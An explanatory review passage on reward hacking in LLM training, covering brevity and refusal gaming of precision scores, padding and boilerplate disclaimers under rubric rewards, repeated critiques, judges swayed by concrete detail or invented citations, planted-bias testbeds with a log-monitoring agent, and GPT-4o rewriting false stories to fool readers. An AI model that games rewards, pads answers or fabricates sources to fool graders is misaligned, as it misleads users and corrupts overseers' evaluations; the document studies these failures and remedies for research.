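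FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They contained an average of 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported, so a reader who asked for a biography learned almost nothing. On F1@20, which measures quantity as well as precision, FAITH scored less than 4 percent, far below every other model.

The relevance filter widened FAITH's lead over the untrained model on biographies from 2.3 to 8.9 points, because the untrained model lost credit for its filler and FAITH had almost none. A filter against irrelevant detail therefore strengthens the incentive to write very little, unless the score also rewards relevant content.

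FAITH's precision also depends heavily on how the program scores answers without claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers zero, which left FAITH with a precision of 10.1 percent on general requests. Leaving them out of the average raised FAITH's precision to 78.1 percent, which would have made one of the least informative models look like the most accurate.

These short answers probably come from FAITH's initial fine-tuning rather than its factuality reward. That stage trains the model on the correct answers to quiz-style questions, which are often a word or a name. Biographies shrank to three words at this stage and stayed that length during reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues also define their task as writing short answers, although they present FAITH as a general method for improving factuality. The result is better evidence about precision as a measure than about how well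 FAITH works on the questions it was built for.

Huang and Chen had warned of this weakness in precision. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a common failure in training, in which models reduced their errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for answers that an LLM judge found more informative than the original model's hardly increased the number of claims.

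Brevity can improve a score without any training. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 questions from the same documents, with instructions to be concise, neutral or detailed. Concise answers scored higher on faithfulness, which measures how well the documents support an answer's claims. The researchers attributed part of this advantage to the answers' length rather than to better use of the documents.

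A model can also raise its accuracy by declining to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested the KnowRL model that its developers had released on 500 difficult short questions, scoring only the questions it attempted:

| | Before KnowRL training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

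The reported accuracy nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward encourages the model to refuse. An attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and a refusal earns 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below two thirds. More refusals aren't necessarily bad for users, who would see 407 fewer wrong answers. But a reader who sees only the accuracy figure could wrongly conclude that the model answers more questions correctly.

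F1@K corrects for brevity, but it can favor unnecessary detail even among models not trained on it. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, on questions that need only short answers. GPT-4o answered briefly and directly, averaging 3.4 claims, of which 74.7 percent had support. Haiku added more background, averaging 5.5 claims, of which 72.7 percent had support. Because K was 4, Haiku scored higher despite its lower precision. Song and colleagues note that making all the models write answers of similar length would be fairer, but the comparison would no longer reflect how people use them.

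## Medical and science answers trained on checklists

Fact-checking rewards credit any supported claim, so a model can earn them with facts nobody asked for. A rubric seems to solve this, because it lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain. In rubric-based training, a grader, usually a language model, marks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, or coverage:

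Coverage = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose someone asks whether allergies can cause a cough and what to take for it. A rubric might have four criteria of equal weight: the answer says that allergies can cause coughing, explains how, names a suitable antihistamine, and advises seeing a doctor if the cough lasts more than eight weeks. An answer that meets the first three scores 75 percent. If the model adds ten sentences on the history of antihistamines, the score stays the same because no criterion rewards or penalizes irrelevant facts.

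The model writes without access to the rubric, so it is uncertain whether a given sentence will meet a criterion. If an extra sentence has probability q of meeting a new criterion that carries a share w of the weight, adding it raises the expected reward by q · w, which is never negative. The precision term in Meta's training run discouraged claims that were unlikely to find support, but coverage discourages an addition only if some criterion forbids it.

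### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this training can go wrong. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, so that even a perfect grader rewards a worse answer. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions from the RubricHub dataset. Language models wrote the dataset's rubrics.

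#### Errors by the grader

To find grader errors, the researchers compared the training grader with a panel of three stronger models on the same answers and rubrics. One training run in each subject used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. Another used a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

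Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the weak grader's medical run peaked less than halfway through training and then declined.

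The researchers sorted 53,447 of these errors by type. In 36 percent, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In another 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or did not support as required. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A model can exploit this last type by adding detail that only sounds related.

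They also proposed a warning signal that doesn't need the panel. The model writes an answer with the rubric in view, and the signal measures how much less probable that answer becomes when the rubric is removed. This gap shrank as the panel's scores rose, and the two measures correlated at 0.91 or more in every run. But the panel scored answers with the same rubrics, so a signal that tracks its scores may still miss a flaw in the rubrics.

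#### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such flaws by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after the medical run that used the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

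| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges agreed that completeness had improved and that correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. Their instructions were to treat padding as a fault and to count false claims, so they may have been stricter about both than an ordinary reader. No human compared the answers as a whole.

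The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, about 26 per question. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented claims, carried 8.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, bloated or off topic.

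| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something or stays within a limit | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

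The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which take the least knowledge to write, since advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question. Mentioning a topic also improved more than stating a specific fact about it. We would expect this from a model that adds whatever is most likely to be on a hidden checklist.

Answers in this run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, versions that met more of the "present" criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. But the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of these criteria met. A factual precision score could therefore miss much of the damage, because a longer answer contains more errors even if the error rate is unchanged.

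The same model's answers to HealthBench questions declined less, by 0.24 points overall. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of the weight to things an answer should avoid. The balance may explain why judging with and without the rubric gave more similar results, but it can't explain why the answers themselves declined less, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases. The answers may have declined less because their length increased less, to 3,444 characters.

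### Answers that start over

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same model and dataset but a different grader, and the answers deteriorated further. Medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. The share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct fell from 46.6 to 25.5 percent. The trained model won only 3.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained one.

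Assuming sentences are of similar length, the necessary and correct text roughly doubled, from about 1,100 to 2,300 characters, while the rest grew from about 1,300 to 6,900. More than four fifths of the added text was therefore unnecessary, wrong or both. The answers might have grown even longer, but training capped the context at 2,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 9,000 characters of English.

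One printed answer, to a question about allergies and coughing, shows where the length came from. The model answers the question, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note and signs off again, writes a second full answer under the heading "Detailed Information", signs off a third time, and starts on "Detailed Medication Guidance". The text breaks off in the middle of a list, after recommending the antihistamine cetirizine four times.

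In a physics example, extra content introduces an error. The model correctly calculates the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then adds a verification step that wrongly describes the force as one that does no work around a closed path. This contradicts the 2π result, but the model returns to it as the final answer. A rubric that checks for the right result would still give the response full credit.

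### How the FORK reward works

Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK to make unnecessary sentences costly. It combines coverage with a measure of precision.

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader lists the sentences that help to meet it. The criterion has one point of credit, which the program divides equally among them, so each of K sentences receives 1/K. A sentence can collect credit from several criteria.
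3. The grader chooses a threshold τ for this answer. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is at least τ.
4. The grader separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
5. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, R, is coverage.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

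With β at 1, precision and recall count equally, as in F1@K. A larger β gives recall more weight.

#### One point made three times

Suppose the model answers the question about allergies in five sentences, all correct, and makes the first point three times.

| Sentence | Criterion it helps to meet | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause a cough. | Allergies can cause coughing | 1/3 |
| A cough can be a symptom of an allergy. | Allergies can cause coughing | 1/3 |
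| So an allergy may be behind your cough. | Allergies can cause coughing | 1/3 |
| Mucus runs down the throat and triggers the cough. | Explains how | 1 |
| An antihistamine such as cetirizine may help. | Names an antihistamine | 1 |

The answer lacks the advice about seeing a doctor, so its coverage is 75 percent, however often it repeats the first point. With β at 1, the FORK reward depends on the threshold:

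| Version | Precision | Coverage | FORK reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point made once, three sentences in all | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Point made three times, τ = 0.5 | 40% | 75% | 52% |
| Point made three times, τ = 0.3 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Point made three times, τ = 0.3, duplicates removed | 60% | 75% | 67% |

A threshold of 0.5 penalizes the repetition, because all three versions of the point fall below it, including the first. With a threshold of 0.3, all three pass and there is no penalty. The grader can't use a high threshold for every answer, because a criterion that asks for three symptoms would also spread its credit over three sentences, and the reader would need all of them.

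The credits alone therefore can't distinguish a list from a repeated point. Ryu and colleagues address this in their instructions to the grader, but not in their equations. After setting the threshold, the grader compares each necessary sentence with the earlier ones and marks it for removal if it only restates one of them. The last row of the table assumes that removed sentences stay in the total but count as unnecessary.

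### FORK and the alternatives

The researchers compared FORK with several simpler remedies on the medical questions. The win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
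| Coverage, with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Coverage, with new criteria at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, but asking directly if each sentence is necessary | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 |
| FORK with β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage while producing answers less than half as long as those from training on coverage alone. With β at 1.25, its coverage matched standard training's at 35.8 percent, and its precision was 49.0 percent. On science questions, FORK won 61.5 percent of comparisons and standard training won 38.6 percent.

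GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers less concise than the untrained model's (4.49 against 5.58) and slightly less correct. It still preferred FORK's answers overall, probably because it rated them more complete and safer.

Rewarding the grader's overall preference gave a win rate almost as high as FORK's, but much lower coverage. For that reward, the grader compared each answer with one from the untrained model, which is also how the win rate works. FORK's reward doesn't use this comparison, so FORK's win rate is better evidence that the answers improved.

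#### Why asking for no padding failed

The first remedy added a correctness criterion and a necessity criterion to every rubric. The necessity criterion required every part of the answer to be needed, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough." Although this described the problem almost perfectly, the model still won only 4.3 percent of comparisons, and its answers were only 8 percent shorter than those from standard training.

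The way the reward is calculated may explain this. With 26 criteria and the two general ones, all weighted equally, an answer gains 1/28 of the total, or 3.6 points out of 100, for avoiding padding. A longer answer that meets two more of the other criteria gains 7.1 points, so padding raises the score whenever it meets at least two criteria that the shorter answer would miss. The actual weights vary between rubrics, but one criterion among so many rarely has enough weight to outweigh the rest.

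A yes-or-no criterion also stops discouraging padding once an answer has failed it, since the answer loses the same 3.6 points for one unnecessary sentence as for fifty. And training compares several answers to the same question, so a criterion that all of them fail doesn't affect which ones it favors.

Giving more weight to criteria for what an answer should avoid hardly helped either, even though the grader could raise those weights several-fold. RubricHub has few such criteria, and most cover specific mistakes rather than padding in general.

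The same idea worked better when applied to each sentence, and how the requirement entered the reward mattered more than its wording. The win rate rose to 44.0 percent when the grader judged directly whether each sentence was necessary and the reward was the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, the share of sentences that passed. Each padded sentence then lowered precision, and high coverage could not make up for very low precision.

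#### How well the grader judges necessity

FORK's weakest point is judging whether a sentence is necessary. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared their grader, a Qwen model, with the majority judgments of three stronger models on 40 answers. The correlation was 0.853 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.703 for factual correctness, but only 0.534 for necessity. None of the other four graders they considered did much better. A model in training could learn to write the kinds of sentences that its grader wrongly marks as necessary.

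That figure comes from asking the grader directly, and the credit system is meant to avoid this problem. Agreement on the threshold step was better, at 0.760. But the researchers report no agreement figure for matching sentences to criteria, the step every credit depends on.

They also tested the credit system by deleting sentences from ordinary answers, starting with those it marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40 percent of the sentences were gone, whereas it fell steadily when they used the grader's direct judgments to choose what to delete. The test is rather circular because the credits come from the rubric and coverage measures agreement with the same rubric. It shows that the deleted sentences didn't help to meet the criteria, but readers might still have needed them.

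FORK counts any sentence that matches no criterion as unnecessary, even if it is useful. If the rubric's author forgot to mention a dangerous drug interaction, a warning about it lowers the model's precision. The warning would not affect a standard coverage score.

The system can also give too much credit. Each criterion is worth one point, whatever its weight in the rubric, so a routine disclaimer can count as much toward precision as the main recommendation. And because the system scores whole sentences, it doesn't penalize padding inside a necessary one. "An antihistamine such as cetirizine, which many pharmacies sell, may help" gets the same credit as it would without the clause about pharmacies. Nobody has reported whether longer training with FORK would produce sentences like this.

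### Critiques that repeat themselves

A similar problem arises when models are trained to critique two answers and choose the better one. These models often make the right choice for bad reasons, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, added a training reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. On 49 hand-labeled critiques, recall distinguished good critiques from bad ones more accurately than any other measure they tried, with 94 percent accuracy when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparison. But when they used recall as a reward, the model learned to produce too many criticisms, since each extra one was another chance to match the human's. The reward rose while the model's performance on benchmarks fell.

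The researchers then switched to an F1 score, which also counts precision. Where no human critique was available, they used a second model that learned to predict this score. In long training runs, the model writing the critiques began to repeat identical ones. Its answers became extremely long, and its choices between answers got worse even as the reward for its critiques kept rising.

Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition worked, but repeating a point can raise precision if the grader counts each repeat separately. Suppose a human makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with three that don't match. The model's precision is 25 percent, its recall 50 percent and its F1 score 33 percent. If it repeats the matching point six more times, seven of its ten points match, so precision rises to 70 percent and the F1 score to 58 percent. The researchers rewarded critiques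 scoring above 50 percent, so the repetitive critique would earn the reward.

As a remedy, they told the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques, much like the extra step in FORK's instructions. They give no figures for how well this worked. Adding precision to a recall reward discourages wrong guesses, but in both cases the grader also needed separate instructions to discount repeats of a correct point.

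### Health benchmarks that adjust for length

Some health benchmarks now adjust scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on the updated model, warns that long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, which can inflate scores. It therefore reports adjusted scores for HealthBench and three related tests. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI estimated the size of the adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity levels.

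| Test | Points lost per extra 500 characters | GPT-5.6 Sol, unadjusted | Average length (characters) | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 27.1 | 1,450 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.3 | 1,511 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |

Other groups have adopted the method. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the formula to its own medical model. In the report's HealthBench Hard tests, KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and scored 25.25 after adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 characters and scored 41.21. Reversing the adjustment gives roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the correction changed which model scored higher.

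The adjustment would also remove most of the apparent progress in the rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their medical run with a strong grader raised the HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8, a gain of 9.6 points. With OpenAI's length penalty for HealthBench, the scores become about 20.8 and 22.2, a gain of 1.4. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured the effect of length on its own models, not on a model trained to cover a rubric.

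#### What a length penalty can't distinguish

The penalty depends on length, not content. A 100-character reminder to see a doctor lowers the HealthBench score by about 0.6 points. If the reminder meets a criterion worth 5 points, the model still gains about 4.4, whether or not the user needed it. The penalty therefore discourages padding that rarely meets a criterion, but not boilerplate aimed at criteria that many rubrics share.

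The bonus for short answers could have the opposite effect if used as a training reward, teaching a model to write very little. Under the published formula, a blank answer that earns no points on HealthBench Hard would receive 15.7 after adjustment, compared with 20.2 for GPT-5.3 Instant's actual answers.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the neutral length differently, at the median length of the tested models' answers to questions of the same type. This allows for some types of question needing longer answers than others, but it has the same weakness as setting K to the median number of claims. If most models learned to pad, the median would rise and padding would look normal. The benchmark reports scores with and without the adjustment, so readers can see the effect of length.

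Models can often avoid a length penalty without learning anything new. *MindEval* (2025), which tests models as therapists, lowered the ratings of models that often wrote more than four sentences at a time. All the models' scores fell, but they returned to roughly their earlier pattern when the researchers told the models to be less wordy.

Developers have already begun to adapt their systems to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose designers shortened its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters by instructing it to "cut verbosity, never content." That reduction adds about 4.7 points to the length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional if the rubric score stays the same. The instructions remove filler and introductions but protect drug names, doses, numerical thresholds and time windows. Clinicians would probably welcome these changes, since they often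 need such details. But training a model on the adjusted score would also encourage it to keep any name or number that might meet a criterion, even if it didn't help the person asking.

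## Judges that mistake concrete detail for quality

Length penalties and claim counts can't distinguish useful details from useless ones. An LLM judge reads the question and the whole answer, so it could detect irrelevant or repeated facts. Meta's training run used a judge for this, and the FORK reward uses a grader to identify the necessary sentences. But detail often accompanies quality in judges' training data, so a judge may learn to reward detail that adds nothing.

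### Concreteness bias

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) define concreteness bias as LLM judges' tendency to give more credit to answers with specific details, such as citations of authoritative sources, numbers and complex terminology. They found it by collecting cases in which judges preferred the worse of two answers, guessing what had misled the judges, and testing each guess on further examples.

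For the question "Is exercise good for mental health?", the better answer says that regular exercise can improve mental health. The worse one says that a 2019 study published by the APA found that at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even cure them. GPT-3.5 and PandaLM, a specialized judging model, both chose the worse answer. PandaLM's stated reason was that this answer "provides a specific study and its findings." Another judging model, AutoJ, did not look the study up but called the answer more accurate because it cited one.

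Park and colleagues built a test set of 80 pairs of answers by hand, 14 of which test for concreteness bias. They kept the longer answer under twice the length of the shorter one so that length would not explain the results. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so each made 28 judgments on concreteness. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Correct on the concreteness pairs |
|---|---|
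| PandaLM | 14.3% |
| AutoJ | 46.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training on ordinary preference data | 92.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, after adding corrective examples | 100% |

The corrective examples are 8,504 pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong. For some, GPT-4 wrote a good answer to a slightly different question. For others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or an irrelevant digression. The instructions for digressions include a sample answer that describes the kookaburra in one sentence and then turns to tourism in Australia.

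Most of the improvement on concreteness came from the ordinary preference data, which raised the number of correct judgments from 15 to 26. Adding the corrective examples fixed the remaining two. These examples helped more across all six biases in the test set, raising accuracy from 66.3 to 85.0 percent. But when Park and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, its accuracy on concreteness fell from 100 to 92.9 percent. They warn that such examples can create a bias in the opposite direction.

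Another limit of the test is that the concrete answer in each pair is the worse one, so a judge can pass by spotting its error. A high score doesn't show how the judge would treat a good answer padded with true but useless facts.

### Repeated lists, invented books and pasta

An older test, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), is closer to a test of padding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased version in front of the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

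Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2. All three correctly rated identical answers as a tie, so the extra items must have caused the failures. The two weaker judges behaved much like a program that counts claims without removing duplicates.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for twelve biases with a method they call CALM. For most of the biases, they made one change to the judge's prompt that should not affect the verdict and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. Two of the changes add empty detail:

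- **Distraction:** A sentence about one of the two assistants says that it loves pasta, especially with homemade tomato sauce.
- **Authority:** An answer gains an invented source. In one example, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a page reference to a nonexistent book on computational mathematics.

The judges kept between 66 and 87 percent of their verdicts after the invented citation and between 71 and 88 percent after the distraction. These figures overstate the bias, because the judges kept only 86 to 93 percent of their verdicts when they saw the same prompt twice. Subtracting these random changes leaves an effect of 1 to 24 percentage points for citations and 4 to 19 for distractions. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses.

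Ye and colleagues also asked two of the models to look for bias in the prompts. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 each identified the authority bias in 84 percent of cases and the distraction in every case. A model can therefore follow a cue when giving a verdict even if it can recognize that cue when asked about it.

### The same tests in October 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of the twelve tests. Their seven LLM judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which Ye and colleagues had also tested, and five models from 2026. They added eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer (here "A is better" and "B is better") without writing any text. A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much as a typed decision model.

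They also added the citations and the padding to both the better answer and the worse one. A judge that dislikes citations would look unbiased, or even unusually accurate, if citations appeared only on worse answers.

The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each change reversed, beyond those that changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. The last two columns show the lowest and highest results in each group.

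| Change | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant note about an assistant | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
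| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |

Answer order hardly affects the newer LLM judges, and unlike GPT-3.5, they don't follow a claimed majority. The typed decision models still show both biases. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer affect all five newer LLM judges more than they affected GPT-3.5. A citation on the worse answer affects two of the five more than it affected GPT-3.5, and the other three slightly less.

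It is not clear that newer models are less easily distracted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changed about 19 and 14 verdicts per 100 in the 2024 study but 4 and 5 in the rerun, so the difference must come from the procedure. For example, in the rerun Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and, where they could, removed the random variation from these two models' replies. Comparing newer models with the 2024 figures would therefore make progress look larger than it is.

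#### From rewarding citations to punishing them

The effect of citations and padding has also reversed. Adding an invented citation or redundant sentences to an answer made GPT-3.5 choose it more often, but made the newer LLM judges choose it less often. At the median, the newer judges picked the better answer in 67 percent of cases without the citations, 89 percent when the worse answer had one, and 31 percent when the better answer had one.

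The judges may be right to react this way. Some of the invented sources are absurd, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela confirms that a bird's last step is to leave its nest, and a judge has reason to distrust an answer that includes it. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges' reaction is wrong.

The judges' reaction to padding is more encouraging. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to pad answers by repeating their content without adding anything new. In one case, it added "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1" to an answer about the price of a pen. When the better answer was padded, the newer judges' median accuracy fell from 97 to 85 percent. The study counts this as a bias, but a developer who wants to discourage padding would welcome a judge that penalizes it.

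The low numbers for padding on the worse answer are weaker evidence because the newer judges had already chosen the better answer in about 97 percent of those pairs, so padding would have had to make up for a large difference in quality. None of the tests adds true names or numbers that sound relevant but don't help, which is the kind of detail a model in training would be most likely to get past a judge.

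#### Using a typed decision model as a reward

Typed decision models are attractive for training because they are cheap and fast, but their probabilities can move without reversing the verdict. On about a fifth of the prompts in the tests of tone, order, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while its verdict stayed the same. These shifts are harmless if a developer only wants to know which answer won, but if the probability is the reward, a model in training can gain from a cue that never changes a verdict.

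Adding an LLM judge as a second opinion may help less than expected. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts misled both the typed decision models and the newer LLM judges.

### How training finds a planted bias

A bias in a judge matters more if a model in training can find it. This is hard to study with ordinary judges, which have many biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a testbed with one known bias per training run. One grader scores each answer against a rubric. Another adds 0.5 to the reward if it detects a particular feature. The rubric score without this bonus serves as the measure of quality.

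They planted four preferences: for particular words, blessing phrases, answers that praise themselves, and a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each preference on health questions from HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset. In six of the eight runs, the model exploited the preference, and the reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or stopped improving. The model did not learn to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench, perhaps because it seldom used them there to begin with.

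| Questions | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. On both sets of questions, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so the model comes across the bonus sooner. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the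 bonus.

None of the planted preferences was for concrete detail. But good answers probably contain more names and numbers than bad ones, so we would expect a model to start exploiting a concreteness bias early in training. Concrete detail is also easy to write, and the feature that Qwen3-4B produced least reliably, the fixed structure, spread most slowly once hacking had begun. When Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the fixed structure only 66 percent of the time and the other three at least 95 percent.

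Hacking reduced or eliminated the model's gains from training. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained without a planted bias. The score reached only 44.4 with the preference for particular words and 43.2 with the preference for blessing phrases, and it fell to 36.1 with the preference for self-praise.

#### Detecting the hacking from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It receives the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and writes code to find when the change began. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it started to within 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents did too, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average.

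A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 points in training, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores didn't help. It judged each point separately, so it could not detect that a phrase had become more common.

Empty detail would probably be harder to detect than these planted features. A program can search for self-praise and blessings because they look much the same in every answer, but useless names and numbers change with every question, so the agent would have to judge whether each one helps.

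### Human readers who relied on detail

People can make the same mistake if they use detail as a shortcut. Psychologists have found that true stories tend to contain more detail than invented ones, so rating how detailed a story is can help a reader detect lies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 243 true and 262 false autobiographical stories to test whether a language model could defeat this method. The writers of the false stories had read a short summary of someone else's experience and imagined the rest.

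In the first study, 981 people read ten stories each. Some rated the richness of detail from 0 to 10, and others rated truthfulness directly. The direct ratings of the original stories distinguished true from false no better than chance. The detail ratings were slightly higher for true stories, with an effect size of 0.30, which means the two averages differed by 0.30 times the typical spread of the ratings.

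GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the false stories to make them seem truthful, and the effect size fell to 0.21. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version with instructions to add details that nobody could check. In one story, the model added lush forests and a lake that "shimmered under the moonlight" to the description of a rented log cabin in Italy. They report an effect size of 0.09 for this version, but the average ratings they report with it imply about 0.23. The first study is therefore weak evidence that rewriting defeats the method.

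The result was clearer in the second study, where GPT-4o was told in its instructions that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. The detail ratings from 302 new readers no longer distinguished true stories from false ones (effect size −0.04). When GPT-4o instead rewrote the stories to fool a simple program that classifies texts by their words, the readers' effect size was 0.36.

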